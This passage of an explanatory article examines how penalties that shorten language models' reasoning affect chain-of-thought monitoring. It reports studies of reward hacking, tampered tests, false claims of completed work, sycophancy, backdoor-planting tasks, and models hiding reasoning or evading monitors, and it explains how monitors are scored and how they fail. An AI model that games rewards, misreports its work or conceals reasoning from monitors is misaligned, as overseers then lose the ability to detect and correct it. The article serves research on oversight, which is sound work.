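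This shows only that self-questioning accompanies success. To test whether it contributes to success, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it at every token while the model played Countdown. Players of this game combine given numbers to reach a target, for example (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

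Over 1,024 games, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Other randomly chosen features related to conversation helped only about four points more than unrelated ones, so the large gain didn't come from just any disturbance to the network.

The experiment shows that the feature causally affects accuracy, but it doesn't show that repetition does. Strengthening the feature made the model check its work about six more times per trace, but it also made the model backtrack more, set more intermediate goals and try more new approaches. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, less than a quarter of the gain came through checking, setting goals and working backwards from the target. Longer traces might also explain some of the gain, since the accuracy figures aren't adjusted for length.

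Countdown also rewards trial and error, and a trace full of "Wait" and "Another idea" may simply contain more attempted combinations. The same words may be less useful on other tasks. ARLCP, which penalizes words such as "wait", improved accuracy on mathematics tests. The two results are compatible if these words matter less than the reasoning that follows them.

### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

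Some methods shorten reasoning by stopping it early, which requires no training. Software monitors the chain of thought and, once the model seems to have its answer, inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that the model may still continue reasoning in its answer.

They tested two such methods. DEER stops the reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer, and DynaSoR stops it when the trial answers stop changing. If the model later wrote a second end marker, that suggested it had kept reasoning after being stopped. QwQ-32B did this in 34% of responses with DEER and 23% with DynaSoR, and the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did it in 16% and 28%, respectively. The rate was below 3% for two other models. The text before the second marker often contained "Wait", but the text after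 it almost never did.

This continuation cancels much of the saving. Without an early stop, the 14-billion-parameter R1 model averaged 4,156 tokens of reasoning and 547 tokens of answer across five tests. DEER cut the reasoning by 22%, to 3,262 tokens, but the answers grew to 1,252 tokens, so the total fell by only 4%.

Some of the continued reasoning was useful. Koh and colleagues made the model pay more attention to the inserted marker, which usually stopped the continuation. These are the results for the R1 model's responses that had continued after a stop by DEER:

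| Test | Responses | Accuracy when the model continued | Accuracy with more attention to the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 99 | 92% | 80% |
| GSM8K | 44 | 84% | 68% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 18 | 78% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 50% | 50% |

The last three rows contain too few responses to mean much, but the drops on MATH-500 and GSM8K amount to 12 and 7 problems. In the responses that hadn't continued, the same change left accuracy the same or slightly higher, so it probably didn't harm the model in general. The continuation was also more common when DEER had removed more of the reasoning. Koh and colleagues conclude that it partly makes up for the removed reasoning. The rest of a model's reasoning may therefore be useful even when the model is already confident in its answer.

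### When deleting filler is safe for accuracy

Deleting filler is safest when the model still writes out the steps that depend on one another. Dots can't replace a long series of such steps, and the written steps already provide plenty of positions for side calculations. If a model writes lines 3 and 4 of the orange trace, deleting "Okay, let me think about this carefully" is unlikely to make its answer worse.

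Repetition is safe to delete if it leads to nothing new, as in a loop that is already repeating word for word. Deleting every "wait" and what follows it is riskier, because one may introduce the attempt that solves the problem. Stopping at the first confident answer is also risky, though less so on problems the model nearly always solves.

A developer can test whether a kind of passage matters by running the same problems with the passage, without it, and with each of its tokens replaced by a dot. If accuracy falls without the passage and the dots restore that accuracy, the model needed the extra positions. If the dots don't restore it, the model was probably using the words.

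The test matters most for models that write very little, such as those Arora and Zanette penalized most heavily. Brauer and colleagues saw gains from as few as 25 filler tokens in models that wrote nothing else, so a phrase with no content could still affect the answer at that length.

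## Is shorter reasoning harder to monitor?

Developers read chains of thought because models often write down what they are about to do, including things they shouldn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models which exploit flaws in their reward or fall for planted instructions often write this in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". If a model can't fix a program and tampers with the tests until they pass, a developer may find the trick spelled out in the reasoning instead of having to spot it in the finished code. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

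Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model would write such things down. It may have to, because it can't work through a long series of dependent steps without writing them down (necessity). Models also tend to think out loud even when they don't have to (propensity). Training with a verifiable reward leaves this tendency mostly alone because it scores only the answer. A length penalty does put pressure on the chain of thought, and it is more likely to remove what a model writes by propensity than what it writes by necessity.

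A chain of thought is monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. Faithfulness is a different property, the degree to which a chain of thought states what led the model to its answer. A faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French, while a trace that leaves out most of what produced an answer might still contain the one sentence that reveals the cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, argues that oversight mostly needs monitorability, which is also easier to test because nobody has to know everything that went on inside the network.

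### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. Of the cases with the behaviour, the true positive rate is the share the monitor flags. Of the cases without it, the true negative rate is the share the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0.

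The product doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. Suppose the monitor that scores 0.76 reads 1,000 chains of thought. If 500 involve cheating, it raises 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones. If only 20 do, it raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. The score is still 0.76, but three in four alarms are false. A monitor with a good score may therefore still be impractical when misbehaviour is rare.

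To calculate the score, researchers need to know what the model really did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Change the input.** The researchers give the model a question with and without some addition, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors option D. If the addition changes the answer, the monitor should find signs of its influence.
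- **Restrict the route.** Experts pick mathematics or physics problems that a model can solve only by way of certain known theorems. If the answer is right, the monitor should find one of those theorems in the reasoning.
- **Check the result.** The model gets, for example, a programming task that is impossible to do honestly. If the tests pass, it must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

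The first kind needs a correction because a model may pick option D for reasons other than the hint. In an example from the paper, a model guesses among four options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it gives the hinted answer in 85% of cases. The researchers can observe only the rise from 25% to 85%, from which they can infer that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. A monitor that flags that share gets the maximum score for true positives. In this example the hint actually caused 80 of every 85, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get the maximum score.

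### What a length penalty could remove

Rewarding shorter reasoning could make it harder to monitor. Suppose a model is unsure about a question, sees the note about the professor and picks D. In one rollout it writes, "I can't decide between B and D, but the professor says D, so D." In another it leaves that sentence out. If D is correct, both rollouts earn the reward for a right answer, but a length penalty ranks the second one higher. The model can give the right answer without writing the sentence, but a monitor needs it to see why the model picked D. Guan and colleagues expect that, in principle, training with a length penalty will teach a model to suppress whatever isn't necessary for its final answer.

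However, developers usually apply the penalty to mathematics problems, which contain no professors' notes, so this training never directly rewards the model for leaving one out of its reasoning. For the argument to hold, the model would have to learn a general habit of omitting what the answer doesn't need and apply it to other tasks. Such habits do carry over to some extent. For example, a Qwen3-4B model trained to reason more briefly dropped methods from a program without mentioning it in its reasoning.

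One reply is that a shorter trace contains less clutter. A monitor could overlook one remark about the professor in 10,000 tokens of repeated arithmetic, but the remark would stand out in a trace of 500 tokens. A second reply is the argument from necessity, which says that if a piece of misbehaviour takes long planning, the model has to write out the plan, just as it has to write out some of the calculations to solve a hard mathematics problem.

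The second reply applies only to misbehaviour that needs reasoning, and following a hint or telling a simple lie takes almost none. Guan and colleagues ran tests in which a model's tools fail and it has to admit that it couldn't do the task. The model can misbehave just by claiming that it did the work, and some of the chains of thought before such claims gave no sign that the model would make them. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks would require extended reasoning, but they call this an open question.

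### Longer chains are usually easier to monitor

Guan and colleagues tested several OpenAI models at different reasoning-effort settings, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Monitorability tended to rise as the chains of thought got longer. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers.

These comparisons use the same model on the same tests at each setting, so differences between models can't explain the trend. But they only test the effect of a user asking for less reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that developers train to be brief. A low setting may also change how the model approaches a task, not just how much of its approach it writes down.

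Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, monitorability rose at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex run. These changes largely matched changes in the number of reasoning tokens. During o3's training, monitorability fell on two sets of multiple-choice questions with planted hints, which Guan and colleagues think was probably because o3 had started to reason less on those questions.

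This is a correlation from two runs, and length was changing along with everything else the models were learning. A model that gets better at using its chain of thought might write both more and more clearly, in which case cutting the length afterwards wouldn't make its writing less clear. OpenAI's post concludes only that reinforcement learning at this scale did not appear to meaningfully harm monitorability.

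Other comparisons show that length is only part of the explanation. Among the models that Guan and colleagues tested without tools, o3-mini had some of the best scores relative to the length of its reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used OpenAI's open-source tests to compare Google's Gemma with DiffusionGemma, a related model that generates text by a different process. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought on every test but was about as easy to monitor as Gemma.

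### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a clearer exception. Its model card, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models, and "significantly lower" monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at "most output token lengths". Shorter reasoning can't account for the whole decrease, because monitors usually did worse on Astra even when the two models wrote about the same amount.

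The news site Forkast links Astra's less legible reasoning to recurrent depth. In general, recurrence means passing a network's results back through its layers so it can take more successive steps before it writes anything. If Forkast is right, Astra has less need to write down its reasoning, so the argument from necessity applies to less of it. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new architectures could have this effect.

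OpenAI also warns that models of this class could evade its monitors. The warning rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. OpenAI says it takes the trend in monitorability seriously, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

### Planted hints

To isolate the effect of shortening, researchers have to train a model to reason briefly and compare it with the original. Arora and Zanette made this comparison for the two models they had shortened with their sigmoid penalty. They planted a hint in the prompt and searched the chains of thought for mentions of it, using keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The models trained with the penalty mentioned the hint less often, as we would expect if shorter reasoning is harder to monitor.

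The two researchers who measured the rate of "wait" in early 2026 came to the opposite conclusion. They gave models 5,000 MMLU questions, first without a hint and then with one, and kept the cases where the hint made the model switch to the suggested option. A language model then read each chain of thought and judged whether the model had given the hint as a reason for its answer. Models trained with a stronger length penalty did so more often. This held for Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model, and the 7B model that Arora and Zanette had trained. The increase was roughly proportional to how much training had shortened the models' answers to MATH-500.

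The results can differ this much on the same model because the two teams counted different things. A model may write, "The professor thinks it's C, but I should work this out for myself," and then answer C. A keyword search counts that as acknowledging the hint, but the judge doesn't, because the model denies relying on it. An invented set of 100 answers that switched to the hinted option shows how both findings can be true:

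| What the chain of thought contains | Original model | Shortened model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason for the answer | 30 | 40 |
| Mentions the hint but doesn't rely on it | 50 | 20 |
| Doesn't mention the hint | 20 | 40 |

The number of cases in which the model mentions the hint falls from 80 to 60, while the number in which it openly says it relied on the hint rises from 30 to 40. The effect on monitoring depends on what the monitor looks for. A cautious monitor might investigate any answer that agrees with a hint the model has mentioned, and it would flag 20 fewer cases. A monitor that looks for an outright admission would flag 10 more.

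The rate at which models mention a hint also varies considerably with whether the hint is at the start, middle or end of the prompt. When the researchers counted mentions as Arora and Zanette had, they had to try different positions before they matched the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one of the trained models. They put the hint in the middle for their main tests because that position is more common in the literature and made the models switch answers most often. A rate from a single hint test is therefore weak evidence of how open a model is in general.

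The increase could have come from shorter answers alone, if the original model was already more open about hints when its answers were short. To check this, the researchers sorted Qwen3-4B's answers by length, took the original model's rate of open reliance at each length, and calculated what its overall rate would have been if its answers had been as short as the trained model's.

Suppose the original model's rate is 40% and the trained model's is 50% (these numbers are invented). If adjusting the original model's rate for length raises it to 44.1%, length explains 4.1 of the 10 percentage points and leaves 5.9 unexplained. In the real data, length left about 59% of the increase unexplained for the most heavily penalized model.

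This shows that length isn't the full explanation, but the 59% doesn't precisely measure the effect of anything else. As with the counts of "wait", answers of equal length may come from questions that differ in difficulty, so matching the questions too could raise or lower the figure.

The researchers also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input, then reversed the question to cancel out any bias toward answering yes. When the chain of thought had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely to say it had used it. This was still true when it was asked about the original model's chain of thought instead of its own. The finding is encouraging, but it applies to questioning a model, not to monitoring that only reads its reasoning.

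They found no convincing explanation for the increase. Their models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and shortening the reasoning further might reverse the result. At every stage of training, the rate of open reliance was highest for answers in the same middle range of lengths, so a model trained to give shorter answers than that could become less open. A study described second-hand by NeuronFeed points that way. In that study, versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B with compressed reasoning mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, although the hints steered their answers almost as much.

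### Three ways of shortening, compared

The broadest experiment so far comes from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. Each model went through three kinds of training separately. One was ThinkPrune's hard limit and another was the Kimi reward, which compares each rollout with the shortest and longest on the same problem. The third, called L1, states a target in the prompt ("Think for 1,000 tokens") and uses the reward

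reward = *correct* − *α* × |target − length|

where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A rollout loses reward for missing the target in either direction, so the model learns to follow whatever target it receives. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

They measured monitorability with OpenAI's method for changed inputs. In one set of tests, the model advised a user whose opinion appeared in the prompt or in files such as emails, and the monitor had to tell whether the model had adjusted its advice to please the user (sycophancy). In the other, the model answered medical exam questions with an added sentence favoring a wrong option, for example that most of the doctor's colleagues believed it.

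Sycophancy stayed visible even in chains of thought up to 70% shorter, and no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views. This comparison measures change from the original models, so it doesn't establish that sycophancy is easy to detect. OpenAI reported very low scores on its own sycophancy test, which asks models to judge personal anecdotes from Reddit.

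On the medical questions, the scores of most of the trained models fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with the 512-token target, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. For Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The same trained model lost little with the 3,000-token target, so most of the drop came from having to fit the reasoning into a small fraction of its usual length, rather than from the training itself.

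That fraction mattered more than the number of tokens. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune training, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Across all the models and methods, the loss on the medical questions had a correlation of 0.68 with how much the reasoning had shrunk relative to the original model's. So a developer can't pick one safe minimum length for every model.

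The heavily shortened traces failed in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the planted sentence. Among answers that agreed with that sentence, the monitor classified it as ignored in 40%, compared with 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the sentence only after making a clinical case for the wrong option, adding that the colleagues were correct. These cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count them as acknowledgements, but they give the monitor no evidence that the colleagues' opinion came before the clinical argument.

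This is hard to reconcile with the project in which shortened models relied on hints more openly, especially as both used a version of Qwen3-4B. The amount of shortening doesn't obviously explain the difference, because that project cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. The penalties, questions, kinds of hint and scoring methods also differed, with OpenAI's measure also counting false alarms. The most cautious reading is that shortening has no single effect on whether a model discloses an influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention two earlier studies whose results also differ. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty above a fixed length reduced it on toy tasks.

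A model's score also doesn't show how often an influence succeeds. A sentence about what doctors most frequently diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's probability of choosing the suggested option by 25 percentage points before training with the Kimi reward and by 39 points after. A monitor that caught the same share of influenced answers as before would therefore miss more of them. Training did not, however, make the models more sycophantic.

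### Less predictable, even with the same explanation

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by asking whether a chain of thought helps a reader predict what the model will do next. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the answer that the first model gave, such as whether a patient has diabetes. It then has to predict the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the chain of thought and once with it. The score is

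(accuracy with the chain of thought − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For the original Olmo3-7B, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.9% with it. That is a gain of 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, or 38%. These are the scores for all the models, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
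| None (original model) | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Kimi reward | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases, but shorter reasoning was not consistently less faithful. The Kimi reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its faithfulness score. Olmo3-7B scored no better with a target of 3,000 tokens than with one of 512.

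Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B decided the diabetes questions almost entirely by the patient's glucose level. It answered yes for every patient in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its chain of thought named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. The chain of thought still presented glucose as the main factor for prediabetic patients, but the answers no longer followed it reliably. The faithfulness score on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

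Readers cannot reliably predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next, however long the chain of thought is. The falling scores mostly reflect this inconsistency rather than training having removed explanations from the text, but some of the loss did come from the text. When the second patient's details changed the model's answer, the chain of thought became a worse guide to that answer in 10 of the 15 cases, by 3 to 8 points. The original models' reasoning was already slightly misleading in these cases. In one trace, the model dismissed a patient's genetic risk and settled on glucose, yet it changed its answer for a patient who differed only in genetic risk.

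The comparison is with the original models, not with copies that had the same mathematics training without any pressure on length. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from training on competition problems rather than from brevity. This matters less for the medical results, because the L1 models' scores changed with the target length.

These are also small models answering single questions, where an outside opinion can sway the answer without any reasoning. The argument from necessity predicts that a length penalty should harm monitoring least when misbehaviour takes planning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing this with SHADE-Arena, a set of long tasks in which an agent also pursues a hidden objective, but in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

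## How can reasoning be shortened and stay readable to a monitor?

It is safest to remove text that neither the model nor the monitor needs, such as the repetition in line 7 of the orange trace. No training method removes only such text, but developers can use the model and effort setting they deploy, the rewards and data they train on, and the tests they run afterwards to limit the loss of useful reasoning.

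### Paying for longer reasoning where it matters

Guan and colleagues found that monitorability tends to rise with reasoning effort, so a developer could use low effort for harmless requests and allow longer reasoning on risky ones.

OpenAI also tested whether using a smaller model helps. A larger model does more computation inside the network for each token, so it may need to write less down. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that spanned roughly a hundredfold range, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several effort settings and compared the monitorability of models that did equally well on capability tests. In general, a smaller model at higher effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor.

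The smaller model needs more computation because it writes many more tokens. The computation for a response is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000 tokens to do as well, the smaller model does 60% more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It uses the same name for the small loss of capability when a developer uses extra compute on a smaller model instead of on more effort from the larger one. Users may also wait longer, which OpenAI did not take into account.

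OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend. The capability tests also covered the same subjects as the training, so the smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar work.

If the reasoning was short, a developer can ask the model about it afterwards. OpenAI kept the prompt, chain of thought and answer in the model's context, asked a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the chain of thought the model produced in response. This improved monitorability on average across four of OpenAI's reasoning models, especially at low reasoning effort, and repeating the question improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question, so the new reasoning was more informative than the reply.

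OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question. Follow-up questions take extra compute only when someone wants a closer look, but they can prevent harm only if they are asked before the model's action takes effect.

### When a length penalty conflicts with the task

Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that a length penalty could reduce monitorability on toy tasks, also proposed a framework in 2026 that predicts when a reward will do so. It divides the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final answer, so it shapes the computation that produces the answer. The chain-of-thought reward depends only on the reasoning text, so it shapes the words. The prediction depends on how the two fit together:

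| Type of reward | Relation between text and computation | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing high-scoring text improves the computation | A reward for sound steps | Monitorability improves |
| Orthogonal | An honest description of the computation can also score well | A reward for writing in capital letters | No effect |
| In conflict | High-scoring text can't describe the computation | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating passes the tests | Monitorability falls |

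Kaufmann and colleagues tested the predictions on two tasks. In one, the model tracks a series of coin flips and gives the final state, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the coin. A length penalty that conflicted with this task made the model use abbreviations, so a reader could no longer be sure what the model was reasoning about. In the other task, the model plants a backdoor in code, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor.

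On both tasks, monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other rewards. The models also had more trouble learning from conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no harm to monitorability.

A length penalty can be orthogonal or in conflict, depending on how much room it leaves. In the orange problem, the model could write "4 crates × 12 = 48 oranges, 48 − 9 rotten = 39" in about 20 tokens. A 100-token limit would cut the repeated checks but leave room for those steps, so it would be orthogonal. An 8-token limit would force the model to write something like "48−9=39", with no labels to show what the numbers count. On a harder problem, even 100 tokens might be too few.

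This favors penalties that stop once the reasoning is short enough, such as DLER's hard limit and LEASH's target length. Arora and Zanette's formula always gives the shorter of two correct answers a higher reward, so it can start out orthogonal and come into conflict as training continues. The framework is also consistent with the L1 results on medical questions, where monitorability fell most with the 512-token target.

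However, the framework mainly covers reasoning that the model needs for its answer, and the model may not need a remark such as "the professor says D". A loose length limit at least leaves room for such a remark.

Models can also hide their reasoning by writing very little. In an experiment, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because the chains of thought became drastically shorter. Monitorability kept falling after their length levelled off, when some were just one filler word, such as "Weasel".

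Guan and colleagues trained a second model not to mention three topics, including reward hacking. Its monitorability fell slightly on only one of their 13 evaluations, so a developer who tests for only one or two kinds of behaviour could easily miss such damage.

### Rewards that contradict the instructions

Training can also leave a monitor with little to go on when no reward applies to the reasoning text. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the task:

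- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward favored answers that exceeded it.
- The model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, but the reward favored the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- The model had to solve a programming problem, but the reward favored code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

By the end of training, the models did what the faulty reward favored in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained with a correct reward. The monitor flagged only 18% of those responses. Its average score on OpenAI's measure was 0.13, worse than flipping a coin. On the first task, the chains of thought were mostly about staying within the word limit, even when the answer was three times too long. In some of the programming runs, the chains of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

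Longer reasoning did not help the monitor. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, gpt-oss-20b's average chain of thought grew from 120 words to 250, but the monitor's score fell from 0.31 to 0.15. The monitor scored 0.37 on the larger gpt-oss-120b, which wrote 236 words, apparently because that model listed many topics to cover, which indicated that the answer would be long. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the average score by only 0.09. The stronger monitor made no difference on the Gemini task, where the models rarely mentioned who had written the responses.

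Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, uses two training runs. During the first, they save responses and their rewards. They then show another model a selection of these responses with very different rewards and have it write eight descriptions of what the reward favors. They keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward.

In the second run, the researchers put this description in the prompt for half of the rollouts, then update the model as if the prompt had not contained it. The model learns to state the goal in its reasoning, in sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

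The monitor then caught 85% of the cheating, and its average score rose to 0.37. It also raised more false alarms, including some about models trained with a correct reward. The retrained models still cheated in 79% of responses, so this method exposes cheating but does little to prevent it. A developer who learns that the reward favors answers that exceed the word limit might do better to fix the reward.

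### Training data

Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning easier to monitor in its early stages, although nothing in the reward asks for this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the size of this gain depends on the training data. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and the 1.5B model distilled from R1, on different kinds of problem. One kind was instruction following, where the model must satisfy constraints that a program can check. The tests mostly used planted hints. These are the average changes in monitorability:

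| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best score from the first 300 steps, which may be partly luck. This affects every row, so the comparison between kinds of data is more reliable than the gains themselves.

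Instruction-following problems also helped when Xiong and colleagues added them at the end. Compared with models trained on everything else, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the 1.5B model. Some of this gain could come from training for 1,200 steps instead of 800.

Models did not reliably become easier to monitor as they became more capable. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt may simply mention planted hints more often, in which case the gain could be smaller for misbehaviour that nothing in the prompt suggests.

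Many studies of length penalties train only on mathematics, which had the worst result in the later stage. Adding instruction-following problems seems a sensible precaution, although Xiong and colleagues did not combine them with a length penalty. They also found that allowing longer responses in training may reduce the gains in monitorability.

### Checking what remains

Whatever a developer chooses, it still has to check the result. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 in two respects. Legibility is whether the user can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the user would need to reach the answer. One of their examples asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

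| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the full reasoning in German, though the question is in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

The legibility and coverage scores don't penalize length or wrong turns as such, but the grader lowered the legibility scores of some traces for being "repetitive and circular". Removing loops can therefore raise legibility, while removing needed steps lowers coverage, so the two scores are useful for comparing a model before and after training with a length penalty.

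Emmons and colleagues grade only correct answers to difficult problems, where the model presumably had to write out its reasoning. Five reasoning models from 2025 scored 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. Scores this high can't distinguish good models from slightly better ones, but they leave plenty of room to show a decline.

A trace with a perfect score can still mislead a monitor, because it might contain every step of a valid solution but omit the hint that made the model choose its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even on tasks where the model needs its chain of thought, and the cause of these failures is still unknown. Emmons and colleagues also advise against training on the scores, since a model could learn to satisfy the grader without becoming easier to monitor.

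The scores therefore can't replace tests of whether a monitor catches particular behaviour. OpenAI has published datasets and code for part of its suite so that other developers can run such tests, though some of the evaluations rely on private data.

### What developers do and disclose

According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI puts no direct pressure on the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This requires hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that score answers. But Yan and Hewitt cite an OpenAI investigation into training that accidentally graded chains of thought, and Guan and colleagues note that pressure on the answers can also affect the reasoning. The stated practice also doesn't clearly rule out a length penalty.

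Developers of open-weight models have no common rule about training pressure on the chain of thought. A survey of their published training methods found that many developers don't mention it. DeepSeek trained R1 with a harmlessness reward that considered both the reasoning and the answer. MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model. Moonshot AI penalized length so strongly in the original Kimi K2 that its reasoning was at most a paragraph long. Most of these developers also begin with supervised training on selected reasoning traces, which influences the reasoning text before reinforcement learning starts.

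Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to report how well monitoring works. They argue that it depends on five conditions and propose a disclosure for each:

| Condition | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access for qualified outsiders to raw traces and relevant details of the model's architecture |
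| People can read it | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| It helps the monitor more than actions alone | Monitor's performance with and without the chain of thought |

According to the audit, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all fully disclosed the last of the five items and partly disclosed the other four. The companies use different tests and definitions, so outsiders can't easily compare the results.

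The list does not include length. Davies and Bearman considered a measure of coverage and verbosity, which tied with legibility in their scoring, but chose legibility because it measures readability more directly. They also mostly left out details of training, which developers consider commercially sensitive. A developer could therefore make all five disclosures without revealing that it had penalized length, although harm from the penalty might show up in the faithfulness or detection results.

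Disclosure also doesn't stop monitorability from declining. OpenAI reported the drop for GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. OpenAI had earlier found that models struggle to control what appears in their chains of thought, even when they know they are being monitored, and that they have less control when they reason for longer. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI now reports that Astra has substantially more control than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the earlier finding is less reassuring for the newest models.

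### Whether to penalize length at all

Some safety researchers would rather let models ramble. They worry that a model under pressure to be brief will learn to choose its words carefully, and might then learn to choose words that avoid suspicion.

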